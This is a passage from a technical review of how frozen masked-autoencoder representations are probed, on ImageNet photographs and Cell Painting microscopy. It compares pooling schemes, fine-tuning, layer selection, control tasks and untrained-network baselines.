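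Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested how far real images resemble this example. They ordered the directions in pixel space by variance and trained a classifier on images from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, after removing some of the directions. The classifier reached 45 per cent accuracy with the highest-variance directions, which explained 90 per cent of the pixel variance, and 55 per cent with the lowest-variance directions, which explained only 20 per cent. The mismatch between variance and accuracy was greater for images with backgrounds, high resolution and fine class distinctions, and small for objects on an empty background.

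Balestriero and LeCun also found that autoencoders learn the high-variance directions first and the more useful ones late. This fits results on ImageNet, where the probe accuracy of masked autoencoders was still rising after 1,600 epochs, while that of MoCo v3 levelled off at about 300. Reconstruction error is a poor indicator of whether a model has learned the useful directions. When Balestriero and LeCun compared models with the same error on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, their accuracies ranged from 50 to almost 90 per cent.

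These results explain why class information has a low priority in reconstruction, but they don't show that a large masked autoencoder discards it. A 16 × 16 colour patch contains 768 values and each token in a Large encoder contains 1,024, so the token length doesn't force the encoder to drop anything. The class information may still be there, encoded nonlinearly.

Masking also changes which features are worth keeping. Bisulco and colleagues worked this out exactly for a masked autoencoder whose encoder and decoder are both linear maps. If X contains one image per row, A is the encoder, B is the decoder and m is the probability of hiding each patch, the average training loss is

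‖X − (1 − m)XAB‖² + m(1 − m)‖GAB‖²

The matrix G is defined so that GᵀG equals XᵀX with all correlations between different patches set to zero, which leaves only the correlations between pixels in the same patch. The first term measures reconstruction error, and the second discourages the model from relying on information within a single patch. With m = 0, the second term disappears and the model is an ordinary linear autoencoder, which keeps the directions of highest variance.

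Suppose each image has two patches, and each patch has one private feature with variance 2.5 and one shared feature with variance 1 that takes the same value in both patches. The shared feature contributes a total variance of 2, so an ordinary autoencoder with room for one number stores a private feature. In the solution Bisulco and colleagues derived, hiding 75 per cent of patches raises the figure for the shared feature from 2 to 4/(2 − 0.75) = 3.2 and leaves the private ones at 2.5, so the masked autoencoder stores the shared feature.

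Object identity is often a shared feature in this sense, because an ear and a paw both indicate a dog. But lighting and background colour also extend over many patches, so masking can favour them too. The linear analysis covers only pairwise correlations between pixels, so it can't describe everything a transformer learns. In the nonlinear models on CIFAR-10, larger decoders kept reducing the reconstruction error after probe accuracy had stopped improving. On ImageNet, hiding patches in a regular grid produced sharper reconstructions than hiding them at random, but lower probe accuracy (66.0 per cent, compared with 73.5 for random masking).

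To reconstruct an image, the model must also track where each patch belongs. Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations*, examined the directions along which patch tokens vary most. In masked autoencoders and other masked models, some of the leading directions mainly distinguished left from right or top from bottom, and tokens varied along them in much the same way for photographs and synthetic noise. The two comparison models trained without masking, one of them supervised, did not show this pattern.

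Removing these directions improved methods that compare embeddings directly but barely affected linear probing. This makes sense because a trained probe can give a direction zero weight, whereas the distance between two embeddings depends on every direction.

### Class tokens, averages and attention-weighted patches

A probe may also do badly because the vector it receives leaves out information that the patch tokens contain. Przewięźlikowski, Balestriero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond [cls]*, found that the class token in a masked autoencoder attends mostly to itself and spreads the rest of its attention almost evenly over the patches. The entropy of that attention, a measure of how evenly it is spread, stays close to the maximum of about 5.3 for 196 patches. In contrastive and related models, the class token concentrates on fewer patches in the later layers.

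Weighting all patches equally is a problem when the object is small. Suppose an object covers 20 of the 196 patches, and its tokens all have the value 1 on a coordinate that marks its class. The background tokens have random values on that coordinate, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a plain average, the object contributes 20/196, or about 0.10, and the background adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.07. An average over the object's patches alone would give 1.

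To weight the patches selectively, Przewięźlikowski and colleagues gave each token zᵢ a score t(zᵢ), computed by a single linear map, and converted the scores into weights that add up to 1:

sᵢ = exp(t(zᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(t(zⱼ)),  pooled embedding = Σᵢ sᵢzᵢ

They trained this map together with the linear classifier and kept the encoder frozen. For a Base encoder, the map adds 769 parameters to the classifier's 769,000. The table gives their ImageNet accuracies in per cent. DINO learns by matching the embeddings of different crops of a photograph, and CAPI is a recent masked model that predicts which cluster a hidden patch's embedding belongs to.

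| Encoder | Average of patches | Class token | Attention-weighted patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE Small | 47.1 | 47.4 | 54.4 |
| MAE Base | 65.8 | 67.8 | 71.6 |
| MAE Large | 73.0 | 75.8 | 77.4 |
| MAE Huge | 73.8 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| CAPI Large | 76.2 | none | 82.4 |
| DINO Base | 71.1 | 76.6 | 75.2 |

With weighted patches, the Large masked autoencoder comes within 0.2 points of the 77.6 per cent that MoCo v3 reached in 2021. The Base version of MoCo v3 scored 75.1 per cent with either the class token or weighted patches. Pooling can therefore account for most of the original gap between the two methods at the Large size, but only about half of the 7.3-point gap at the Base size.

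The effect can be much larger on tasks that depend on small details. When classifying 200 bird species, weighting the patches raised the accuracy of the Base masked autoencoder from 45.8 to 65.9 per cent, and that of CAPI from 25.9 to 79.7 per cent. Someone who had tried only the plain average might have concluded that CAPI hardly represents the differences between bird species.

*Attention, Please!* (Psomas et al., 2025) compared many such attentive probes and introduced one that uses several sets of patch weights. Each set comes from a learned query vector, and the probe joins the resulting averages into one embedding. With 64 queries, it reached 75.6 per cent accuracy on the Base masked autoencoder, compared with 67.7 per cent for a linear probe on the class token. The attentive probe had just under 1.4 million adjustable numbers, while the linear probe had about 0.8 million.

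The additional parameters are not the main reason for the improvement, since a reduced version with just over 200,000, about a quarter as many as the linear probe, still reached 70.3 per cent. When Psomas and colleagues replaced individual sets of weights with a plain average, accuracy fell most for the sets that had focused most closely on the object. This suggests that the probe gains accuracy by finding the object.

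An attentive probe is not strictly a linear probe. Its final classifier is linear, but the patch weights depend on the image, so the prediction isn't a linear function of the tokens. Its higher score shows that a small nonlinear readout can extract class information from the frozen tokens, but it isn't further evidence that the classes are represented linearly.

Even a strictly linear probe can score below the best accuracy a linear classifier could reach. When Psomas and colleagues added a linear map between the average patch token and the classifier, accuracy rose from 66.7 to 68.0 per cent. Two consecutive linear maps are equivalent to one, so the original probe could have represented the same solution, and the improvement must come from how the probe was trained. Differences of about a percentage point between published linear probes may have the same cause.

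Pooling also matters for images other than photographs of objects. In *Channel-Aware Probing for Multi-Channel Imaging*, Marikkar, Husain and colleagues (2026) studied multi-channel microscopy and satellite images. They reduced the gap between frozen encoders and fine-tuning from 21 to 7 per cent by first encoding and pooling each channel separately.

### Masked image models in 2025 and 2026

Masked autoencoders that predict pixels now score well below the best frozen encoders on ImageNet. The February 2026 version of the comparison by Psomas and colleagues includes the following results, in per cent. The nearest-neighbour method trains no classifier and assigns each image the class of the training images with the most similar embeddings. SimMIM is another masked model that predicts pixels. The fine-tuning scores come from the models' original papers, which used somewhat different training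 set-ups.

| Encoder | Nearest neighbours | Linear probe | Attentive probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimMIM Base | 15.1 | 51.5 | 65.1 | 83.8 |
| MAE Base | 46.1 | 67.7 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| DINO Base | 76.1 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
| MAE Large | 58.2 | 76.0 | 79.3 | 85.9 |
| CAPI Large | 76.7 | 81.5 | 83.6 | not reported |
| DINOv3 Large | 85.3 | 86.6 | 87.1 | not reported |

A linear probe on the frozen DINOv3 encoder scores higher than a fully fine-tuned masked autoencoder of the same size. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because DINOv3 learned from about 1.7 billion images and the masked autoencoder from the 1.3 million in ImageNet. DINOv3 also combines masked prediction with an objective for the image as a whole.

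CAPI is more informative about masking itself, since it uses only masked prediction and was trained only on ImageNet. Its linear probe score is 5.5 points higher than the Large masked autoencoder's. A model trained with hidden patches can therefore learn features that a linear probe reads fairly well, which makes predicting pixels a more likely source of the difficulty. The two models also differ in patch size and other details, so it isn't certain that the prediction target caused the gap.

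CAPI's results also show how loosely researchers use the term "linear probe". Przewięźlikowski and colleagues found no class token in CAPI's architecture, so they averaged its patch tokens and obtained 76.2 per cent. Psomas and colleagues report 81.5 per cent and do not list CAPI among the models for which they used an average. The 5.3-point difference is about as large as CAPI's lead over the masked autoencoder.

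The ranking of models can also change with the readout. The Base masked autoencoder scores 67.7 per cent with a linear probe, against 74.3 for BYOL, an older model that learns by matching altered copies of a photograph, but it leads by 75.6 to 75.1 with the attentive probe. SimMIM is almost 26 points behind DINO on linear probing but one point ahead after fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning as an alternative test

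Reversals like these have led some researchers to regard fine-tuning as the fairer test. Kaiming He and colleagues argued that linear probing misses features that are strong but nonlinear. To support this, they froze most of the Large encoder and fine-tuned only the last few of its 24 blocks. Tuning a single block raised accuracy from 73.5 to 81.0 per cent, and tuning only half of that block, the part that processes each token separately, gave 79.1 per cent. With four to six blocks tuned, accuracy was close to that of full fine-tuning. MoCo v3 had a higher linear probe score than the masked autoencoder but was less accurate whenever at least one block was tuned, by 2.6 points with four blocks.

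Fine-tuning accuracy is the more relevant number for someone who wants the most accurate classifier and has the resources to train it, but it is weak evidence about the original embedding because fine-tuning replaces that embedding. He and colleagues also trained a Large vision transformer on the ImageNet labels from random weights, and it reached 82.6 per cent. A network can therefore exceed 80 per cent accuracy through training on the labels alone. Starting from the masked autoencoder's weights added 3.3 points and reduced the training on labels from 200 epochs to 50. These are benefits of pre-training, but they concern what the network can learn from its starting weights.

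Przewięźlikowski and colleagues observed the change in the embedding directly. After fine-tuning, the class token of the Base masked autoencoder attended to the patches much more selectively, as in contrastive models. A linear probe on that token scored 67.8 per cent before fine-tuning and 80.0 per cent afterwards. Both scores are valid, but fine-tuning changed the encoder, so only the first score reflects what the masked autoencoder had learned from reconstruction.

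Lighter forms of fine-tuning raise the same issue. LoRA, which adds small trainable corrections to the encoder's weights, reached up to 76.7 per cent accuracy on the Base masked autoencoder in tests by Psomas and colleagues. That is only about one point more than their attentive probe, which left the encoder unchanged. They found that LoRA altered the features considerably when applied to all layers.

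Partial fine-tuning lies between the two tests. When only the last block is trained, the first 23 remain frozen, so this is in effect a nonlinear probe on the output of block 23. The 81.0 per cent is evidence that this output contains class information that one further block can extract. But that block has about 12.6 million adjustable numbers, compared with about 1 million in the linear probe, and it learned from 1.3 million labelled images. The more of the network a researcher trains, the less the result depends on what the frozen part had already learned. The pooling results are easier to interpret in this respect, because 769 additional numbers leave little room for learning a new representation.

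Fine-tuning scores also need to be compared with those of the same networks trained without pre-training. On CIFAR-10, the networks of Bisulco and colleagues reached 83 to 84 per cent accuracy without pre-training and more than 95 per cent when fine-tuned from a masked autoencoder. Pre-training raised accuracy by about 12 points there and about 3 on ImageNet, even though the fine-tuned scores were high on both.

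## Masked autoencoders on microscopy images

Anyone can check whether a photograph labelled "dog" contains a dog. Many microscopy labels instead record what researchers did to the cells, and the effect may be too subtle for an expert to see. If a probe predicts such a label on new images, there is a real difference between images with different labels, but it is harder to tell what it is.

### Cell Painting and well averages

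Most of the evidence comes from Cell Painting, a procedure that stains cells with six fluorescent dyes. The dyes reveal eight parts of the cell (Hayir, Crawford and Lu, 2026, *MorphoHELM*), and a microscope records them in five or six images, called channels. The cells sit on plates with hundreds of wells, and each well receives one perturbation, such as a drug or a genetic change.

The genetic perturbations are of two kinds. Small interfering RNA (siRNA) destroys the messenger molecules that a cell makes from a gene, which silences the gene partly or completely. CRISPR disables a gene by cutting its DNA, which is called a knockout. An siRNA often affects other genes too, in much the same way each time. CRISPR leaves some cells unchanged. An expert judged that 31 of 124 cells looked untreated in five images of one type of knockout that Donhauser and colleagues examined.

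Averaging over the cells in a well suits microscopy images because random differences between cells tend to cancel, while a change that most cells share remains. If three quarters of the cells respond to a knockout and their tokens move by v, the average over all the cells moves by 0.75v.

The average also includes the space between cells, so it reflects how crowded the well is. Treis, Moshkov and colleagues (2026), in *Same Encoder, Different Winner*, fine-tuned several encoders and tested whether they could match wells with the same perturbation across batches. On one set of siRNA images, a masked autoencoder's score fell from 0.57 to 0.26 when everything around the central cell was blanked out. These encoders were not frozen, but the result makes it risky to assume that a probe for a perturbation relies on the shape of individual cells.

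### Five probing tasks

Donhauser and colleagues probed MAE-G, a masked autoencoder with 1.9 billion parameters and 48 transformer blocks that represents each token with 1,664 numbers. Kenyon-Dean, Wang and colleagues had trained it on more than 8 billion crops from 16 million microscopy images (*ViTally Consistent*, 2024). The table gives the results for block 33.

| Label to predict | Classes | Wells | Chance (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | Information (bits, at least) |
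|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell type | 23 | 110,971 | 4.3 | 97.2 | 4.2 |
| Experimental batch | 272 | 80,000 | 0.4 | 87.8 | 6.6 |
| siRNA perturbation | 1,138 | 81,224 | 0.09 | 51.6 | 4.2 |
| CRISPR knockout | 5 | 79,555 | 20 | 94.6 | 1.9 |
| Functional gene group | 39 | 57,863 | 2.6 | 32.1 | 0.8 |

All five scores are far above chance, but in *Deep Learning for BioImaging*, Svatko, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) found that untrained networks rival trained ones on a considerable share of microscopy benchmarks.

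The last column makes tasks with different numbers of classes easier to compare. It follows from Fano's inequality, which gives the least information that a classifier's answers can carry about the correct class. For K equally common classes and an error rate q, this is

log₂K − h(q) − q log₂(K − 1),  with h(q) = −q log₂q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

The first term is the uncertainty about the correct class before seeing the probe's prediction. The second is the remaining uncertainty about whether the prediction is right, and the third is the uncertainty about which other class is correct when the prediction is wrong. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

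The siRNA probe's 51.6 per cent accuracy can be stronger evidence of a detailed embedding than the knockout probe's 94.6 per cent. Even a perfect score on the five knockouts would provide only log₂5, or about 2.3, bits of information, while the siRNA probe provides at least 4.2 bits. The siRNA probe also had far fewer examples to learn from, with about 71 wells per siRNA in the whole data set compared with almost 16,000 per knockout. Researchers use these five knockouts as benchmarks because their effects are strong and consistent. An encoder that captured only a few dramatic changes, such as widespread cell death, could therefore do well on them and still fail to tell most of the 1,138 siRNAs apart.

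The probe's accuracy is weaker evidence about genes, because each siRNA has its own consistent side effects, and a probe could use these to identify the siRNA without detecting the loss of the gene it targets. The siRNAs in this data set also produce fairly strong effects, according to Kenyon-Dean and colleagues, which makes the task more feasible.

Functional gene groups come closer to what biologists want to know. Each group contains genes with related roles, such as those for the proteasome, which breaks down unwanted proteins. The score of 32.1 per cent is hard to interpret because the highest achievable score is unknown. Many knockouts cause no visible change, and Kenyon-Dean and colleagues do not expect all the genes in a group to have the same effect.

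A high score on this task would not prove that the encoder represents the groups either, because the training and test wells come from different experiments but can involve the same genes. In a similar task, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues used 40 groups with 348 genes in total. By Cover's count, a flat boundary in 1,664 dimensions can separate any subset of 348 points in general position from the others. If each gene had its own recognisable average embedding, a probe could learn the members of a group one by one, even if they had nothing in common. Testing the probe on genes left out of training would rule this out, and training it on randomly assembled groups would show how much memorisation contributes.

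### Why batches are so easy to identify

The batch probe provides at least 6.6 bits of information, more than any other probe. This is unsurprising for a masked autoencoder, because masking favours features that many patches share, and stain strength and lamp brightness affect the whole image.

The probe's 87.8 per cent accuracy at predicting batch, which researchers would rather remove from the embeddings, shows that high accuracy on a label does not mean the label matters biologically. This score does not by itself invalidate the siRNA result, because a linear probe can ignore directions that carry only batch information. Researchers usually correct for batch differences before they compare embeddings by distance.

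Donhauser and colleagues tested their probes for the four biological tasks on separate experiments, which prevents a probe from succeeding by memorising which perturbations appeared in which batch. Hayir and colleagues recount that reported accuracy on the siRNA images of RxRx1, a public data set, fell from over 80 per cent to about 40 when researchers began to hold out whole batches. The batch task cannot be split this way, because a probe can only predict experiments that were in its training data.

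Splitting by experiment leaves some problems. Many studies put a perturbation in the same position on every plate, and position affects the images, for example through conditions near the plate's edge. A probe could therefore use position to identify the perturbation even in new experiments. The split also applies only to the probe's training data, so the encoder's unlabeled training data may still include the test images.

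### Probing every block

Kenyon-Dean and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression to the output of each transformer block, using one task with siRNAs and one with gene groups. On the siRNA task, MAE-G's balanced accuracy peaked at 0.51 at block 38 of 48, compared with about 0.47 at the last block, a relative difference of 8.5 per cent. On the gene-group task, the best score was 0.32, which was about 5 per cent higher than at the last block in relative terms, or roughly 1.5 percentage points.

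A likely reason for the decline is that the last blocks prepare the tokens for the decoder. This would match the results on ImageNet, where a deeper decoder left the encoder's output easier to probe. But encoders that do not predict pixels also peaked early on these images. The largest DINOv2 model, which was trained on photographs, peaked at block 16 of 40. Its later blocks may specialise in objects and scenes that are irrelevant to cells. An untrained vision transformer showed no such peak, so the pattern seems to come from training. *Intermediate Layers Encode Optimal Biological Representations in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) reports that middle layers also have an advantage in models of gene activity.

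Donhauser and colleagues tested more directly how the readable information relates to reconstruction. In MAE-G, a single linear map W reduces each token from 1,664 numbers to the 512 that the decoder receives. Any token x is therefore the sum of a row-space component, which determines Wx, and a null-space component, which W maps to zero. At the encoder's output, the null-space component doesn't reach the decoder.

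Probes for genetic perturbations did as well on the null-space component as on the whole token, but clearly worse on the row-space component. The row space's smaller number of dimensions doesn't explain the gap, since probes on a random 512-dimensional part of the token also did better than those on the row space. Most of the easily readable information about perturbations therefore lies outside the row space, which is the part of the token that the decoder can use directly.

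Donhauser and colleagues see this as support for the idea that the encoder uses linear concept directions internally. That is possible, because later blocks can move information from one component to the other. But the same result would appear if the information were a by-product that no later block used. They acknowledge that there is little evidence beyond high probe scores that masked autoencoders rely on linear directions.

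### The 60 per cent improvement

Kenyon-Dean and colleagues report a 60 per cent improvement in the "linear separability" of genetic perturbations over a Large masked autoencoder from Kraus and colleagues' *Masked Autoencoders for Microscopy are Scalable Learners of Cellular Biology* (2024). Balanced accuracy on the siRNA task rose from about 0.32 to 0.51, but neither model makes the classes linearly separable in the strict sense.

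The figure also compares the new model's best block with the old model's last block. If both models use their last block, the gain is about 47 per cent (1.6 divided by 1.085). Most of the improvement therefore comes from the model and its training, but these changed in several ways at once. MAE-G has six times as many parameters and was trained on more crops, from a selected set of images.

MAE-G's reconstruction loss uses no labels, but labels influenced the selection of its training images. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues reduced 93 million images to 16 million, mainly by discarding perturbations that did not change cells consistently. To find these, they needed to know which wells had received the same perturbation. They also used a model trained on the labels of RxRx1, the data set behind the siRNA task. The selection therefore affected which differences between cells MAE-G had the most opportunity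 to learn.

### Probe scores and known gene relationships

If probe accuracy measures something biologically useful, encoders with higher scores should also do better on tests that don't involve a probe. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues computed an average embedding for each of 17,063 knocked-out genes, corrected for batch effects and measured the cosine similarity between every pair of genes. They then measured recall, the share of 145,447 known relationships from five databases that fall among the most similar 5 per cent or the least similar 5 per cent of pairs. Random embeddings would score about 10 per cent.

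A separate test of replicate consistency compares similarities between wells with the same perturbation in repeated experiments to similarities between wells with different perturbations. Its KS statistic is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The table compares each encoder's last block with the block chosen using the probes.

| Encoder | Training images | Selected block | Recall, last → selected (%) | KS, last → selected |
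|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 Giant | Photographs | 16 of 40 | 32.7 → 37.5 | 0.29 → 0.33 |
| DINOv2 Large | Photographs | 12 of 24 | 35.7 → 38.8 | 0.34 → 0.36 |
| MAE Large | Photographs | 11 of 24 | 37.4 → 37.8 | 0.34 → 0.35 |
| MAE Large | Microscopy, 93 million | 15 of 24 | 44.4 → 44.3 | 0.52 → 0.57 |
| MAE Large | Microscopy, 16 million | 20 of 24 | 44.4 → 44.7 | 0.59 → 0.59 |
| MAE-G | Microscopy, 16 million | 38 of 48 | 45.4 → 45.4 | 0.60 → 0.63 |

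Across all the models, probe accuracy on the gene groups had a rank correlation of 0.97 with recall on StringDB, one of the databases, and 0.91 with replicate consistency. Encoders that did better in probing therefore nearly always did better on these tests too. This is useful because a full evaluation of MAE-G's last block took 4,000 GPU hours, and probing takes much less.

The relationship is weaker among the best models. The 60 per cent gain in siRNA accuracy came with only a one-point rise in recall, from 44.4 to 45.4 per cent. Moving from MAE-G's last block to block 38 improved probe accuracy and replicate consistency but left recall unchanged. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the models, and much of that order comes from the large difference between encoders trained on photographs and those trained on microscopy.

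The two measures also share some of their sources. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues drew on the same databases to assemble the gene groups, and the main version of each test used knockouts from the same collection of images. The recall test, however, covers about 50 times as many genes and uses no trained classifier. In a further test on images from other laboratories, MAE-G again had the highest recall, although all scores were much lower.

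### What choosing a layer does to the evidence

Kenyon-Dean and colleagues define the best block as the one with the highest balanced accuracy on the test data. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, because a block is more likely to be selected if chance raised its score on that test set. Suppose all 48 blocks had the same true accuracy, near 50 per cent, and the test set contained 10,000 wells. Each score would have a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, and if the errors were independent, the highest score would exceed the true accuracy by about 1.1 points on average.

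The real bias is probably smaller, since neighbouring blocks have similar outputs and tend to make the same mistakes. The choice of block also seems to matter little within a certain range. Donhauser and colleagues used block 33 instead of block 38, and their scores on nearly identical tasks were almost the same (51.6 and 32.1 per cent, compared with 51 and 32). The search alone is therefore unlikely to explain the 4-point advantage over the last block on siRNAs, though the 1.5-point advantage on gene groups is less certain.

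In the five-task table, the search could inflate the gene-group score most directly, because the block was chosen using that score alone. The best solution is to choose the block on one set of experiments and report its accuracy on another. In comparisons, every model and control should get the same search, because an encoder with 48 blocks has more chances to score high by luck than one with 12.

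Selecting a layer also narrows the conclusion, because a high score at block 38 doesn't show that the encoder's final output is equally readable.

### Pooling across stains

The channels of a Cell Painting image show different structures, which creates a pooling problem that hardly arises with photographs. Marikkar and colleagues passed single channels through pre-trained encoders and compared the resulting class tokens. The tokens' cosine similarity was close to 1 for the red, green and blue channels of a photograph but about 0.5 for microscopy channels.

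Encoders that accept varying numbers of channels usually turn each channel into its own patch tokens and process all of them in one sequence. With C channels and N patches, self-attention then mixes C × N tokens. Channel-aware probing instead runs the frozen encoder on each channel alone, pools the N tokens within each channel and then pools the C results:

zₖ = g(tokens of channel k),  z = g(z₁, …, z_C)

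Here g is a trained pooling function, the same one in both steps.

Marikkar and colleagues compared standard and channel-aware probing on JUMP-CP, a set of eight-channel images covering 160 drug treatments and an untreated control. The accuracy of OpenPhenom, a small masked autoencoder for microscopy, was 33.8 per cent with standard probing, the lowest of three encoders, and 71.4 per cent with channel-aware probing, the highest. A network trained from scratch on the labels reached 69.2 per cent.

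The improvement depends on the data and on the pooling function. On CHAMMI, another microscopy benchmark, OpenPhenom gained only about 3 points. With a different encoder on JUMP-CP, accuracy rose only from 31.1 to 31.5 per cent using the single weighted average from the ImageNet experiments of Przewięźlikowski and colleagues, but from 39.3 to 64.8 per cent using a more flexible function. This may be because a single average adds all the channels together, so if a drug makes one structure grainier and another smoother, the two changes can cancel. Like the attentive probes on ImageNet, these readouts are not strictly linear, so the higher scores are not evidence that the encoder represents drug effects linearly.

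Concatenating the channel embeddings avoids the cancellation and keeps the probe linear. *Scaling Channel-Adaptive Self-Supervised Learning* (De Lorenci, Yi and colleagues, 2026) did this with an encoder trained by the DINOv2 method on one channel at a time. On a test of recognising new categories of protein location in cells, a nearest-neighbour classifier scored 29.6 and a linear probe scored 65.0. Locating a protein requires comparing its channel with the channels that show the cell's structures, which this encoder could not do. The linear probe could combine the channels and ignore differences between cell types, which dominated the distances between embeddings.

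### Other training methods and three-dimensional images

De Lorenci and colleagues also trained a masked autoencoder and a DINOv2 model of the same size on the same 7.7 million images, one channel at a time. The table shows the results with frozen and fine-tuned encoders. The drug treatment scores are accuracy, and the rest are F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Task | MAE, frozen | DINOv2, frozen | MAE, fine-tuned | DINOv2, fine-tuned |
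|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein location | 54.0 | 61.7 | 64.3 | 66.8 |
| Cell type | 90.8 | 91.1 | 90.1 | 90.4 |
| Drug treatment | 39.3 | 45.2 | 57.5 | 62.2 |
| Cell-cycle stage | 89.4 | 90.5 | 93.1 | 93.6 |

Fine-tuning reduced the masked autoencoder's disadvantage on protein location from 7.7 to 2.5 points, so part of the original gap came from how the information was arranged in its features. The masked autoencoder still scored lower than the other model, whereas in the 2021 ImageNet comparison it scored higher than MoCo v3 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did not improve results on cell type, because that was already easy for a linear probe to read.

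These results conflict with those of Kenyon-Dean and colleagues, whose DINOv2 models for microscopy overfitted and did worse than a small masked autoencoder at matching drugs to their target genes. But they had not found a training recipe that worked, and they trained on all channels together. The available comparisons therefore do not show that either method is generally better for microscopy.

Kardoost, Gleiter and colleagues (2026), in *3D Masked Autoencoders are Robust Learners of Volumetric and Multimodal Cellular Representations*, used a stricter split than the gene-group tasks. Their linear probes predicted which of 17 cell compartments contain a protein. The test images showed only proteins absent from the probe's training set, so the probe could not succeed by memorising each protein's location. A masked autoencoder trained on three-dimensional images reached a mean average precision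 of 0.56, compared with 0.54 for a two-dimensional version, a difference no larger than the variation between test runs.

The score rose to 0.62 when Kardoost and colleagues also trained the three-dimensional encoder to match its embeddings to those of a language model for protein sequences. The probe still received only the image embedding, but part of its success now came from training on sequences, so the score can't be attributed entirely to reconstructing hidden patches.

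## Comparison with untrained networks and simple baselines

Perturbations often change microscopy images in large, simple ways. A toxic drug leaves fewer cells in the well, and a gene knockout can dim a whole channel. A probe can score far above chance on any embedding that preserves brightness or cell density, including one from a network with random weights. Researchers therefore repeat the test with controls that lack some of the information a trained encoder could provide.

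### What each control isolates

Probing an untrained network measures how much the architecture contributes to accuracy without training. The architecture alone can be enough to predict a target that varies smoothly with the image (see the random-features proposition). The difference in probe accuracy between the trained encoder and this control measures what training added.

Pixel statistics contain much less information than an untrained embedding. Svatko and colleagues computed the mean, standard deviation and skewness (asymmetry) of the pixel values in each channel, which gives 18 numbers for a six-channel image. Rearranging the pixels at random would leave all 18 unchanged, so they contain no direct information about shapes or positions. If they predict a label well, brightness and contrast are enough to predict it.

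A baseline that uses only the cell count shows how much of the result density can explain. A linear regression on the count can fit only a straight line, whereas an embedding may contain nonlinear functions of the count. To make the comparison fairer, Svatko and colleagues gave the regression 16 functions of the count, including powers and logarithms.

Features from CellProfiler, a widely used program that measures the size, shape, texture and brightness of cells, are a more demanding baseline. They describe real cell structure, so an encoder that only matches them has not necessarily used a shortcut. The comparison shows how much a learned embedding adds to these hand-designed measurements.

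### Random labels and control tasks

Training a probe on random labels tests how much it can achieve by memorising. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) developed this idea for language models. Its probes predicted the part of speech of each word in a sentence from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every distinct word one of 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

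A linear probe reached 97.2 per cent accuracy on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe's extra 0.1 points on the real task are weak evidence about what the vectors encode, because it was also much better at memorising.

Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 compared with 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words, which helps on both the real task and the control task.

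Selectivity is also harder to interpret because control accuracy depends on the embedding as well as the probe. The same kind of probe scored 71.2 per cent on the control task with embeddings from one layer and about 65 per cent with those from the other. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that control accuracy reflects the probe alone, after selectivity contradicted the paper's other evidence about which probes learn the task by themselves.

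Studies of image models often use a simpler control, shuffling the labels of individual images. In *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025), linear probes trained on shuffled labels for 1,000 classes scored between 0.02 and 0.20 per cent on test images, where chance is 0.1 per cent. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) also reports poor performance with shuffled labels for object classes, counts and spatial arrangements.

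A probe trained on random labels learns nothing that helps it classify new images, so these low scores were almost inevitable, and a high one would have suggested a mistake in the procedure. Shuffling also breaks the link between a label and its spurious correlates, so the low scores are not evidence that the probes ignore spurious correlations, although *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* treats them that way. If every photograph of a cow has a green background, a probe can use the background with the real labels and still fail with shuffled ones.

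In Hewitt and Liang's control, all occurrences of a word share a random label, so an equivalent control for images requires groups of images that do the same. The randomly assembled gene groups suggested above for the five-task table would meet this requirement if each gene kept its random group in every experiment.

### Gene knockouts with and without training

At the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Svatko and colleagues presented the most detailed comparison with untrained networks for microscopy. They took frozen embeddings from four depths of each network. The untrained networks included vision transformers, ResNets and a minimal network that applies one layer of random filters and averages the results over the image.

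One of their data sets, RxRx3-core, contains Cell Painting images of 736 gene knockouts. They drew three subsets with ten images per gene, combined the embeddings into one profile per gene and ranked all pairs of genes by cosine similarity. Recall was the share of known gene relationships among the most similar 5 per cent of pairs, so random ranking would give a recall of about 0.05. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues also counted the least similar 5 per cent in their test, so the scores are not directly comparable.

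| Features | Average recall | Standard deviation across subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel statistics | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| CellProfiler | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Untrained vision transformer, Large | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| OpenPhenom | 0.20 | 0.02 |

OpenPhenom, the small masked autoencoder for microscopy, beat the untrained transformer by less than the variation between subsets. Vision transformers trained on photographs did about as well as untrained ones. Pixel statistics alone scored 0.11 above chance, compared with 0.15 for OpenPhenom, so brightness and contrast are enough to get most of OpenPhenom's advantage over guessing.

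Two encoders could reach the same recall by finding different relationships. To check for this, Svatko and colleagues compared how the models ranked about 270,000 gene pairs. The rankings from pretrained and untrained vision transformers were highly correlated, and both also correlated with the rankings from DINOv3 and the single random layer. This is stronger evidence than equal recall that the embeddings share much of the same signal. But the correlation covers all pairs, so it does not prove that the models retrieve exactly the same known relationships.

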